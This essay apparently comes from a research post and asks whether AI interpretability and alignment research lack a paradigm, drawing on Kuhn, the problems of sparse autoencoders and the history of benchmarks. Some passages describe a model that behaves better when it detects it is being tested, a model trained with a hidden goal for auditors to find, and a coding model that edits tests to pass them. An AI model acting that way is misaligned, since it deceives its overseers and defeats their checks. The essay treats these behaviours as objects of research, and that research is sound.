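x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is how strongly that direction is present. Most of the z's are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the z's. The penalty favours fewer and weaker entries, at some loss of accuracy. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 entries for a small Google model whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 entries active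 at a time.

Many entries each seemed to stand for one thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language, and this began Sharkey's second wave. Some of the work that followed looks a lot like normal science. For example, the penalty made the programs understate how strongly a feature was present, a fault researchers named shrinkage. They knew what was wrong, could measure it and expected a fix to exist, and several groups soon proposed fixes.

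Other anomalies have been harder to resolve. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad entry often splits into several narrow ones. An entry for mathematics, for example, might become separate entries for algebra and geometry. The method provides no criterion for where the splitting should stop. Small dictionaries miss features, but the entries in large ones do not seem to be basic units either.

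Rewarding a dictionary for using few entries also causes a related fault called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" entry also carries the information that the word begins with L, the general entry can stay off for that word, and using one fewer entry improves the training score. Someone who reads the general entry as "begins with L" will then wrongly conclude that "lion" does not. Sharkey concluded from such cases that sparsity is probably not the right thing to optimise.

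Researchers also disagree about how to handle a feature that needs several dimensions or is spread over several layers, and the theory does not explain why features are arranged as they are. Sharkey believes many of these difficulties arise because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.

He thought a practical test was the decisive setback. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples, did better and took little compute. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods matched the autoencoders on several tasks, though it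 could not rule out that they were useful for others.

### Whether the crisis is real

Sharkey said he had felt for a few months that the field was in crisis, but he acknowledged that many colleagues did not share this feeling and were still making progress. Two studies from 2026 provide stronger evidence for his view than he had then.

Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could check which ones a dictionary found. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four dictionary designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally take as a good sign.

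They then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and fixed part of each autoencoder at random values so that it could not learn properly. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones. In one test, a language model described an entry and a second model used the description to predict when the entry would be active. The altered autoencoders scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of editing specific facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. A good score on these tests may be necessary for a good dictionary, but it cannot show that the dictionary has found anything the network uses.

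*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the measures in SAEBench, the usual set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of the measures gave some autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each, from different random starting points. On several measures, a different variant scored highest in each of the three runs. Only seven of the 34 measures could reliably tell the variants apart, and four of those measure reconstruction. A small improvement found in a single run could therefore easily be due to chance.

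Kuhn's builder of an instrument for measuring wavelengths had a theory of what a wavelength was. The designers of these tests have no comparable account of a feature, so they have to rely on proxies whose connection to features is uncertain. This is a worse position than having a hard puzzle. Even so, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the poor results mostly concern concepts researchers already had in mind, and that dictionaries are much better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

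Sharkey mentions another sign of crisis from Kuhn's account, that researchers turn to philosophy. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want philosophers to help clarify the subfield's concepts and methods. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for inferring a network's mechanisms from observations of it, a step they say also causes trouble in neuroscience. Both papers fit Sharkey's account, but people also write about foundations when a field has barely started, so the papers alone don't show whether interpretability is in crisis or preparadigmatic.

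### Adam Shai's objections

Sharkey hopes that a third wave will come from parameter decomposition, a method he helped to develop. It splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The parts must add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and any one input should require as few of them as possible. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to remove it without changing the network's answers to unrelated questions. Sharkey calls these parts mechanisms. A feature can then be defined as a property of the input that activates a mechanism, which would give the subfield the definition of a feature that it lacks.

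Adam Shai, who also studies the internal structure of neural networks, was not convinced that this was fundamentally new. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in one of Sharkey's paragraphs and showed that the result described what people were already doing. Sharkey replied that he had never called the method a new paradigm, and that he expected it to resemble the second wave because he had designed it to fix the second wave's anomalies. Another reader doubted that requiring the parts to add up would help much, since a researcher might explain many small parts and still be unable to explain one large one. Sharkey had admitted that the method was not yet robust or practical enough to be proven on large networks.

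Shai's more basic disagreement was about neuroscience. Sharkey blamed its slow progress on the difficulty of studying brains. Shai suspected that scientists also lacked the right framework. He offered artificial networks as weak evidence, because they are easy to experiment on and researchers using the inherited ideas have still made limited progress. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a similar worry in 2017. They applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simple microprocessor, whose workings engineers fully understand, and the methods did not reveal how it processes information. Sharkey agreed that the framework might be wrong but thought that the next good one could be quite close to current ideas.

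Shai then asked what anyone should do differently depending on whether the subfield was preparadigmatic or merely had a poor paradigm. Sharkey was not sure it mattered much. He thought knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, though not a huge amount.

### Tan and Benson-Tilsen on good paradigms

Daniel Tan, an interpretability researcher, had argued in an earlier post that the subfield lacked good paradigms. He thought a good paradigm should explain the existing evidence, apply widely and give other researchers something to build on. He tested three candidates.

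He thought most highly of Anthropic's 2021 mathematical account of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The account is rigorous and applies to every transformer, but he considered it too low-level. Similarly, a complete account of an animal's chemistry would be accurate but a poor way to find out whether the animal has goals.

Tan was more critical of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in the space of activations. If a researcher looks for a concept's direction and doesn't find it, she can blame her data or her model, or decide that the concept was never a real feature. He complained that the hypothesis mostly explains successes after they happen.

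The third candidate was superposition. Tan thought it was basically right, but he did not think the success of sparse dictionaries proved it. In an example he borrowed from Jake Mendel, animals come in three kinds and differ in leg length and tail length. A sparse dictionary would probably learn one entry for each kind. The entries would be easy to interpret, but the researcher would miss both variables that actually explain the animals.

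Sharkey also considers the inherited paradigm a poor one, so he and Tan disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepted Sharkey's history too, but asked what he should call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, if not "preparadigmatic". He suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Tan replied that people could just say the subfield "lacks good paradigms". Benson-Tilsen still wanted a single adjective, because he thought such fields had a lot in common and a name would help people discuss how to work in them.

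His complaint is compatible with Sharkey's argument, since a group can have a paradigm that is no use for the problem outsiders care about. But it changes premise 1, which must now be that researchers' shared standards are bad or irrelevant. The history of the subfield cannot establish that without some independent idea of what good standards would be.

### Practical tasks as a replacement standard

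In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a paradigm in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the subfield's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI and picks a "proxy task" that it can test on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researcher that she had moved towards the goal.

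Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become better at detecting when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this detection, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the network, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a simpler way of finding the direction. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the subtracted direction might itself have contained ideas related to misbehaviour, and so caused some of the misbehaviour observed, but doubted it.

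The team regretted spending much of 2024 on reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what people could do with a lower error. The researchers said they learned far more from practical tasks, where several of their predictions were wrong.

One critic argued that this confuses how well a method performs against simpler alternatives with how much it reveals about the way a model works. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. Studying a network's internals usually takes more resources than using methods that ignore them. If researchers judge both by the same metric, only the internal work that scores higher will continue, and people will gradually stop recognising any progress except improvement on that metric. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had a related worry about asking in advance how research will be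 useful. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change.

The team had anticipated some of this. It warned that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit confessions, and told researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal. It also pointed out that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. But the colleagues had some of the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so a good search of them could help reveal the goal. The critic did not count how many promising projects had been abandoned because they lost to a simple method, so this displacement is still a prediction. It is a plausible one, because people also spent months improving reconstruction error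 without having settled what it meant.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding models. He compared shallow methods to fixing software by changing settings until it runs, which gives no warning of when it will break again. He argued that researchers can measure full understanding, for example by disabling everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the circuit still produces the model's behaviour. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they do this in new models that they train to be simple, which is easier than explaining a model somebody else has built.

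Gao admitted that he had no watertight definition of "full understanding", and that every existing method scored zero on the strictest measures he could think of. A reader asked what he meant by the term, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. If a well-supported partial answer was enough, the reader did not see why Gao's project was more ambitious than DeepMind's.

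### Why a crisis also needs people who can frame problems

Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about what should count as solved and whether solving it would matter. Critics of the definition of a feature are working on an earlier step, and Korznikov and Chanin are working on which results only look like success. These are most of the steps of problem formulation. So even if Sharkey is right and premise 1 is false of his subfield, its members still have to do much of the work that the argument assigns to a field without a paradigm. Orgad, Barez and colleagues reach a similar view from the practical side in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, where they say the main thing missing is criteria for evaluating research, not new methods.

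A field in crisis gives a newcomer more to start from than a preparadigmatic one. Sharkey had a list of anomalies that any replacement for sparse dictionaries would have to explain, and he designed parameter decomposition around it. Someone who follows Benson-Tilsen's advice to read very little would not know the list. So in interpretability, learning what others have tried is probably part of learning to frame a good problem, though the same may not be true in agent foundations.

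The case also bears on premise 5, because Korznikov and Chanin exposed the weak measures with ordinary machine learning techniques. They compared trained systems with partly random ones, repeated runs from different starting points and built artificial data with known answers. This work showed researchers that high scores on the existing tests were no substitute for a definition of a feature, though it did not supply that definition.

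## The case that the Kuhnian description misleads

Sharkey and Benson-Tilsen disagree about which of Kuhn's categories fits interpretability, but both find the categories useful. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, is less sure. He thinks people who call alignment preparadigmatic often take the wrong advice from Kuhn and would learn more from the history of large engineering projects. Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, thinks "preparadigmatic" describes the habits of one community better than it describes the problem. Both objections are compatible with the view that alignment researchers lack shared standards.

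### Solving problems that rival schools recognise

Kwa starts from Kuhn's claim, in his second chapter, that a paradigm gains its status by beating its competitors on a few problems that practitioners have "come to recognize as acute". He concludes that a paradigm is an approach people have seen work, so a researcher in a preparadigmatic field should aim for results that nearly everyone finds impressive, including people who began with different ideas. For alignment, he suggests looking for problems that matter to five different groups of researchers. The people he chooses to represent these groups range from Nate Soares of MIRI to David Bau, a university researcher who studies the internals of neural networks.

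Kwa's view conflicts with Wentworth's advice that newcomers should put a lot of effort into explaining their frames. Kwa doesn't believe that schools merge because their members read one another's explanations and settle on an average. He wants researchers to learn what the other schools consider important and then solve some of it with their own methods. He later added that they would first have to develop those methods on some problems.

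The history of electricity partly supports him. Anyone could get a shock from a Leyden jar, so Franklin did not have to persuade the other schools that it needed explaining. But the jar's inventors found it by working within the fluid theory, not by asking their rivals which problems mattered. So work within a single school's frame can produce a problem that every school recognises.

Alignment researchers may have some research problems in common. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model edits the tests its program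 is supposed to pass.

Most alignment researchers would probably call it a fault when a model edits tests to make its code pass, but they might not agree on what fixing it would show. Suppose a team trains a model until it stops editing tests, even in unfamiliar projects. An engineer may regard this as a real advance. A theorist may reply that the model has only learned which tricks people catch, and that a more capable successor will find others. Benson-Tilsen's low opinion of similar experiments suggests that some theorists would react this way. The two share a name for the problem and an example of it, but they have no common test of success.

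In such a case, nobody can follow Kwa's advice until somebody creates a problem that both the team and the theorist recognise. The team could ask the theorist what result would change her mind, but she could hardly answer without doing what Wentworth recommended and explaining her frame. If the team instead chose a problem because everyone already knows how to measure it, they would risk the drift towards easy problems that Wentworth described in his post-mortem.

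*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes enforceable norms for the field, including preregistration (recording the planned test before seeing the results). It builds on essays by Nora Ammann, who asked what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress but deliberately set no formal norms. Preregistration would stop the team from changing its definition of success after the experiment, but the engineer and the theorist would still have to decide which definition to register.

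Kwa's standard also depends on how researchers come to find something impressive. In a forum discussion about paradigms, one participant wanted the field to get better at agreeing on what counts as progress, whether or not it ever became paradigmatic. Another worried that explicit rankings of research would be easy to game, and that people would follow them instead of making up their own minds. Electricians could check Franklin's results by repeating his experiments, but where researchers have no comparable check, a result may impress people because its author is already well known.

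### The comparison with the Apollo programme

Kwa thinks alignment researchers have given too much attention to preparadigmatic science and too little to complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme. One of his reasons is that AI safety aims to build something, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, where researchers may disagree even about what an explanation is. Kwa believes that people in AI safety agree much more about their goals and are mainly confused about how to achieve them.

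President Kennedy gave Apollo a clear goal, to land a man on the moon and return him safely before the decade was over, and the public could tell whether it had been met. Neither "good for humanity" nor Shimi's "well-behaved" provides such a test. Kwa's description fits better where the goal is modest, such as a coding assistant that never deletes files without permission.

Apollo's engineers also had a settled theory of motion. Margaret Masterman, who worked on computing and language in Cambridge, remarked that Newtonian mechanics works so completely that it has become part of the technology of launching satellites (*Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, ed. Imre Lakatos and Alan Musgrave, 1970). Wentworth used satellites to make a similar point about what alignment lacks. So the example of Apollo's navigation doesn't show that engineers can manage without a paradigm, because Apollo's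 engineers inherited one.

The Saturn V's engines are a better example for Kwa. In early versions of the main engine, the burning fuel sometimes oscillated violently enough to destroy the engine, and no theory told the engineers how to prevent it. They set off small bombs inside running engines to start the oscillation, measured how quickly it died down, and redesigned the plate that injected the fuel until the engine recovered reliably. They didn't have to wait for a mature science of combustion, but they did have to turn an unpredictable failure into one they could produce and measure, which is problem formulation. The comparison therefore weakens the link between formulating problems and lacking a paradigm, since engineers with plenty of established science had to do it too.

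Kwa also expects a theory of agents to look more like biology than physics. Physicists can often find a concept, such as temperature, that makes the laws simple. If agents are messier than that, much of the work will remain even after researchers understand the broad picture and can talk to one another easily, because they still won't know the exact mechanisms. This is an argument against Wentworth's hope for a kind of thermometer for abstractions, though Kwa presents it as a guess about theories nobody has yet.

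Another of his reasons has weakened over time. Alignment researchers used to have no artificial agents to study, so they could not develop testable theories. Kwa thought Kuhn's account already suited interpretability better than the rest of alignment, because interpretability researchers had fairly capable systems to examine. He expected it to become more useful elsewhere as people learned to measure agency, misalignment and control.

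He also complains that the terms cause misunderstandings and that Kuhn's account has little empirical support beyond the case studies in his book. He said he would change his mind if someone defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure and tested Kuhn's claims on data since the 1960s.

The historian L. Pearce Williams made a similar complaint in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, and his example shows why such a test would be hard. Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like perfect normal science, with each step following from the last. His diary, notes and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Williams wondered how many apparently normal scientists were revolutionaries in private. In machine learning too, we can't tell from a researcher's benchmark papers which questions they considered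 and left out.

The lack of testing is a good reason to distrust predictions borrowed from Kuhn, such as that alignment will converge on a paradigm and then advance faster. It weakens premise 1 much less, because one can ask researchers about their standards and compare the answers without any theory of how sciences mature.

### Who calls alignment preparadigmatic

Holtman describes himself as an alignment researcher outside effective altruism. He reported that he had seen the claim that the whole field is preparadigmatic almost exclusively on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and in agendas and courses from the same circles. Writers elsewhere also said that the field needed more research and new ideas, but they did not call it preparadigmatic. His working thesis was that people could learn more about effective altruism than about alignment from the claim.

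He argued that the forums hide work that already follows a paradigm. Some authors choose a set of assumptions and use it to design a mechanism for keeping an AI system under control, as he had done himself. He said that posts about such work rarely got many votes, while posts about the lack of a paradigm, or about the first steps of a new one, often did. Several funders had also said they wanted to support preparadigmatic research, which gave their grantees a reason never to leave that stage. He added that someone who rejects every existing paradigm is excused from reading other people's work and from examining the policies it might support.

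A reader asked Holtman for examples, suggesting that interpretability and work on biased data were paradigmatic, while agent foundations and Christiano's proposals were preparadigmatic. The comment was garbled, but the reader seemed to worry that a well-defined problem might not be the one people actually care about. Holtman agreed that the first two were paradigmatic, because machine learning researchers as a group supported them. He noted that working on dataset bias had been a career risk only a few years earlier. But he thought agent foundations and Christiano's proposals might be paradigmatic too, for a different community. This view is close to what Kuhn wrote in his Postscript about early schools, but it doesn't answer the reader's worry about relevance.

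The exchange also separated two problems that premise 5 blurs together, poor incentives and the wrong tools. The reader had cited Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, who believed that very few institutions were making focused attempts at the most important questions. Holtman took this as a complaint about incentives. He understood Wentworth and MIRI to be saying instead that those institutions were using the wrong tools. If incentives are the main problem, machine learning researchers may already be able to frame alignment problems but have little reason to do it. Paying them to work on those problems would then help more than retraining them.

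Holtman's observation rests on his own reading, but a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gives it some support. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. Many of these used established methods. Papers in one large cluster studied how to keep a learning system within fixed constraints, and addressed mathematically well-defined questions about stability and optimal behaviour. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on neural networks and with classifiers that must cope with noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of control theory, reliability engineering and computer security.

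Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not review the forums, however, and stopped searching in November 2023. Peer reviewers also tend to favour work that meets standards they already accept, just as forum readers, if Holtman is right, favour posts about the lack of standards. The search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it would have picked up much ordinary research on robustness. When they sorted the papers by risk, the largest group concerned noise and outliers, and the smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes the question of whether an AI system would let people correct it. Established tools were therefore common in the literature as a whole, but they found the least work on a risk that forum authors write about a great deal.

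Whether the Kuhnian description fits also depends on where one draws the field's boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It argues that researchers and governance organisations use a narrower concept in practice and treat some research that meets the definition as marginal. A community that leaves out settled work will find the rest unsettled, while a reviewer who counts every paper on noisy data can make the same field look mature. Holtman's objection is a good reason to give little weight to how often people repeat the claim that the field is preparadigmatic, but only examining particular subfields can show whether it is true.

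### What Kuhn's older critics add

According to Kindi in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, the chemist and university president James Conant warned Kuhn in a 1961 letter that readers might dismiss him for using "paradigm" as a "magic verbal wand". Masterman later counted at least 21 senses of the word in Kuhn's book. She admired Kuhn and thought that scientists plainly do the puzzle-solving he described, though people often cite her count against him.

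Masterman sorted the senses of "paradigm" into three groups: a way of seeing the world, a set of habits that a community shares, and a concrete device for solving puzzles. She thought the device was fundamental because new sciences often start without a theory, from a trick that works on one subject and the insight that it applies to another. Her best example was the genetic code, where biologists used the letters, words and punctuation of language to describe chemistry. Sparse dictionaries would be a paradigm of this kind if they revealed the variables that networks use. Researchers have the trick but disagree about whether the insight is sound.

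Masterman also thought Kuhn had confused two early states of a science. In one, nobody has a paradigm and research is hard to tell from philosophy. In the other, researchers have too many paradigms. Each group can solve puzzles with its own technique, sometimes very skilfully, but every technique covers something narrower and more trivial than the subject people care about. The groups' working definitions conflict, so they keep arguing about fundamentals and the field as a whole makes no lasting progress. She saw this excess of paradigms in the psychology, social science and information science of her time.

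This fits alignment better than the single label "preparadigmatic", because it is compatible with both Sharkey's view of interpretability and Benson-Tilsen's. It also weakens premise 1 as a claim about every subfield, since a group with its own technique can have shared standards. The worry about relevance remains, and Masterman shared a version of it. She warned of "premature" normal science, in which fashionable researchers imitate one another without checking that their technique suits the subject, and she thought computers made this easier by giving an impression of scientific efficiency. She conceded that people can tell a new line of research from a whole new science only in hindsight.

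Karl Popper, who held that science advances by bold guesses and attempts to refute them, accepted that normal science exists but considered it a danger. In his essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he wrote that the normal scientist "has been taught badly" and has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it. He recalled a friend complaining in the 1930s that his engineering students wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience and were uneasy with unsettled theories.

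This anecdote about engineering students seems to anticipate premise 5 by half a century, but it provides no evidence about machine learning. Popper's main disagreement with Kuhn weakens the argument for alignment. He thought that few scientists in the historical record were normal in Kuhn's sense. Even a botanist who only describes plants keeps meeting real problems, such as where a species grows and how it differs from its neighbours, and these lead to experiments. If Popper is right, researchers in settled fields formulate problems all the time, and alignment needs more of an ordinary skill. He also blamed teaching for the normal scientist's narrowness, which implies that better teaching could correct it.

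Popper rejected the idea that people must share a framework to argue rationally. Supporters of rival theories of matter had argued since antiquity, and he thought their discussion had been fruitful. His view gives alignment's schools a reason to keep criticising one another while they disagree about fundamentals, and it counts against Kwa's low opinion of explaining frames. But Popper also wanted scientists to be somewhat dogmatic, because someone who gives in to criticism too easily never finds out what a theory can do. Newcomers who play Benson-Tilsen's game of breaking every design might keep that in mind.

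The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend objected to how some readers used Kuhn. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he described social scientists who told him they now knew how to improve their field by restricting criticism, reducing the number of general theories to one, and making that theory the paradigm. Shimi rejected almost the same plan for alignment. Feyerabend's objection applies to anyone who wants to rush alignment into a consensus, but a person can accept premise 1 without wanting that.

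### The four disputed questions

The argument does not depend on the word "paradigm". Without it, supporters and critics would still disagree about four questions, and evidence could help answer each one.

1. What does benchmark-driven research train people to do? Premise 5 implies that it mostly teaches them to raise a score somebody else has chosen. A reader of Popper might expect them to ask regularly what the score leaves out. Holtman's distinction matters here as well, since people may have learned to frame problems in a field that rarely rewards them for it.
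2. How settled is each alignment subfield? Its members may or may not agree on the main problems, on how to measure progress and on a few model solutions. Whether the problems they agree on are relevant is a further matter.
3. Is problem formulation a separate skill in people? If it is, some researchers who are excellent at solving given problems should be poor at framing new ones, and employers would have to look for the skill directly. If the two abilities nearly always go together, alignment could recruit strong researchers from almost any technical field.
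4. How do AI systems fare with and without a given problem? A system might do well when people supply the data and the scoring rule but badly when they supply only a vague concern. In that case, human skill at framing problems would limit how much alignment research people could hand over to AI systems. If systems did equally well in both conditions, a shortage of people with that skill would matter less.

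## What benchmark-driven machine learning trains researchers to do

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers at Bell Labs released in the 1990s, and for some years people in machine learning regularly tried new techniques on it. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark for prediction has four components: a learning problem (which digit does this image show?), a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric (the share of digits a model gets right) and a public leaderboard. A student who downloads MNIST therefore knows what to work on, what counts as success and whose result she has to beat, whereas researchers in Kuhn's early schools had to settle all of this for themselves.

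A benchmark can serve one function of an exemplar by giving researchers a standard for judging solutions. It doesn't show them how to solve the problem or what to try next, so they look to the winning entry for that.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 2009 a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled with the objects in them. The team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to label the photographs, because no university could have afforded it otherwise. From 2010 researchers competed every year to classify the images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses per image. All five guesses were wrong for 15.3% of images with AlexNet, compared with 26.2% with the runner-up.

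In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of AI research through 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers. They point out that AlexNet had almost the same design as a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million weights instead of about 10,000.

Other researchers learned from AlexNet to approach a problem by collecting a very large set of labelled examples and training a large network on graphics cards. It also gave them new puzzles, such as how to add more layers and whether the same approach would work for speech or translation. Koch and Peterson compare the small leaderboard gains that followed to Kuhn's normal science. In their count of papers from 14 leading venues, work on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) began to rise sharply in 2013, while work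 on rival methods stayed flat. LeCun and others founded a deep learning conference that year, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalled a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thought people started to change their minds only after seeing striking results on a benchmark they broadly understood. Kwa recommends roughly the same approach to alignment researchers, which is to solve problems that rival schools already recognise. In deep learning, though, the rival schools recognised the problem because Li's team had spent years building the benchmark.

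AlexNet's success did not explain why it worked. François Chollet, who has written widely used deep learning software, told Koch and Peterson that people in the field build systems and test them on benchmarks but don't really have theory. "We're doing engineering," he said. So a community can acquire an exemplar and a standard of success while knowing little about why its methods work. Masterman thought new sciences often begin this way.

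### From rival schools to a common task

Koch and Peterson call the first three decades of AI research, before benchmarks drove the field, a "proto-science". John McCarthy wanted programs to reason by formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated how people solve problems, while Frank Rosenblatt built networks inspired by neurons. Nobody knew enough about the mind or the brain to decide between these approaches, and computers were too weak to test them on anything but toy problems.

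DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant-holders reacted.

AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after companies had promised too much for programs that relied on hand-written rules. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, had proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings their programs had never processed. The most accurate team would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based program and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". They were the only two entrants, and the statistical model won narrowly.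 It beat the rule-based program decisively the next year, when five more teams competed.

The score was crude. It ignored meaning, and a missed "the" counted as much as a missed "not". Yet within two years it settled a dispute that decades of argument had left open, and nobody had to agree on what intelligence was. DARPA had picked the problem, divided it into tasks and defined success, so the researchers could concentrate on solving the tasks.

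Mark Liberman, a linguist who has described this history, calls the arrangement the common task framework. A colleague complained that it was like being in first grade again. But Campolo (2025) recounts in *State-of-the-Art* that researchers who had resented the tests were soon running them on their own models as often as they could, and that Liberman described the cycle of training and testing as "addictive". Campolo thinks a community that accepts a benchmark begins to solve puzzles in Kuhn's sense. He adds that results on a benchmark cannot explain why people chose it.

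Campolo also quotes the statistician David Donoho, who concluded that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied common tasks systematically. Common tasks might produce success, or people might set them where success is easy to score. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little from this record about problems that are hard to score.

Daniel Burfoot thought a shared score was sometimes not enough. His *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) called AI "a field without a paradigm" more than twenty years after the first speech contest. He argued that in a mature field, the later chapters of a textbook build on the early ones, but readers of the standard AI textbook who wanted to work on language or robots did not particularly need the early chapters on search.

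He made an exception for computer chess, where any idea that helped a program win was a contribution and took little effort to check. Researchers in automatic planning also had benchmarks, such as delivering a set of packages with the least time and fuel, but in his view they had made little progress in decades of work. Even the basic version of their general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method. When a new system scored higher, he suspected that its designers had exploited special features of the test problems. Planning researchers had rules for an acceptable solution but no good reason to expect that a general solution existed, so their problem met only part of Kuhn's definition of a puzzle.

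Burfoot proposed his own paradigm, in which researchers would compete to compress large collections of text or images. A program can compress English well only if it predicts English well, because it has to give short codes to likely sentences and longer ones to unlikely sentences. He predicted that a small community working on this would one day far outperform specialists at translation and parsing. Much of this has since come true with language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word. However, he had expected progress to come from an increasingly refined theory of text, while their developers relied on larger networks and more data.

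Burfoot formulated a problem by proposing a better score, so a benchmark can be the product of good problem formulation. The difficulty for premise 5 is identifying who in machine learning formulates the problems and who works on the resulting benchmarks.

### What a doctoral student practises

Suppose a doctoral student raised the score on the skin photographs from 91% to 93%. Before she publishes, she repeats the training from several random starting points in case the gain was luck. She had changed three things at once, so she removes each in turn to see which helped. She tunes the older method as carefully as her own so that the comparison is fair, and she keeps the test photographs out of the training data. Each run takes a few hours, so she can try dozens of variants in a month.

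Benchmark-driven machine learning trains researchers to work fast, make controlled comparisons and build complicated software that runs reliably. Alignment researchers need these skills too, as Korznikov and Chanin's work showed.

A researcher who tests her skin-lesion classifier on a standard benchmark never has to explain why a missed melanoma should count the same as a missed wart, or show that doctors would make better decisions with her program. If a reviewer asks why she used that benchmark, she can answer that other researchers use it too.

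Koch and Peterson describe a field that increasingly allowed this answer. In the 1980s and 1990s, authors often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could weigh accuracy against the amount of data needed. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. A record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main venues, and the safest career move was to make a small change to the current best model. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power might bring diminishing gains, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

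They also report that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses. A student elsewhere is therefore likely to work on a task that somebody at one of those institutions chose.

Koch and Peterson's history is good evidence about what the field rewarded up to 2021, where it ends, but much weaker evidence about what people learned. They interviewed programme managers, inventors of well-known methods and prominent critics, but did not observe what students do when given a vague concern. They also attribute the narrowing of the field only partly to benchmarks. Large companies had the data and computers to make networks bigger, and had little reason to explore riskier ideas.

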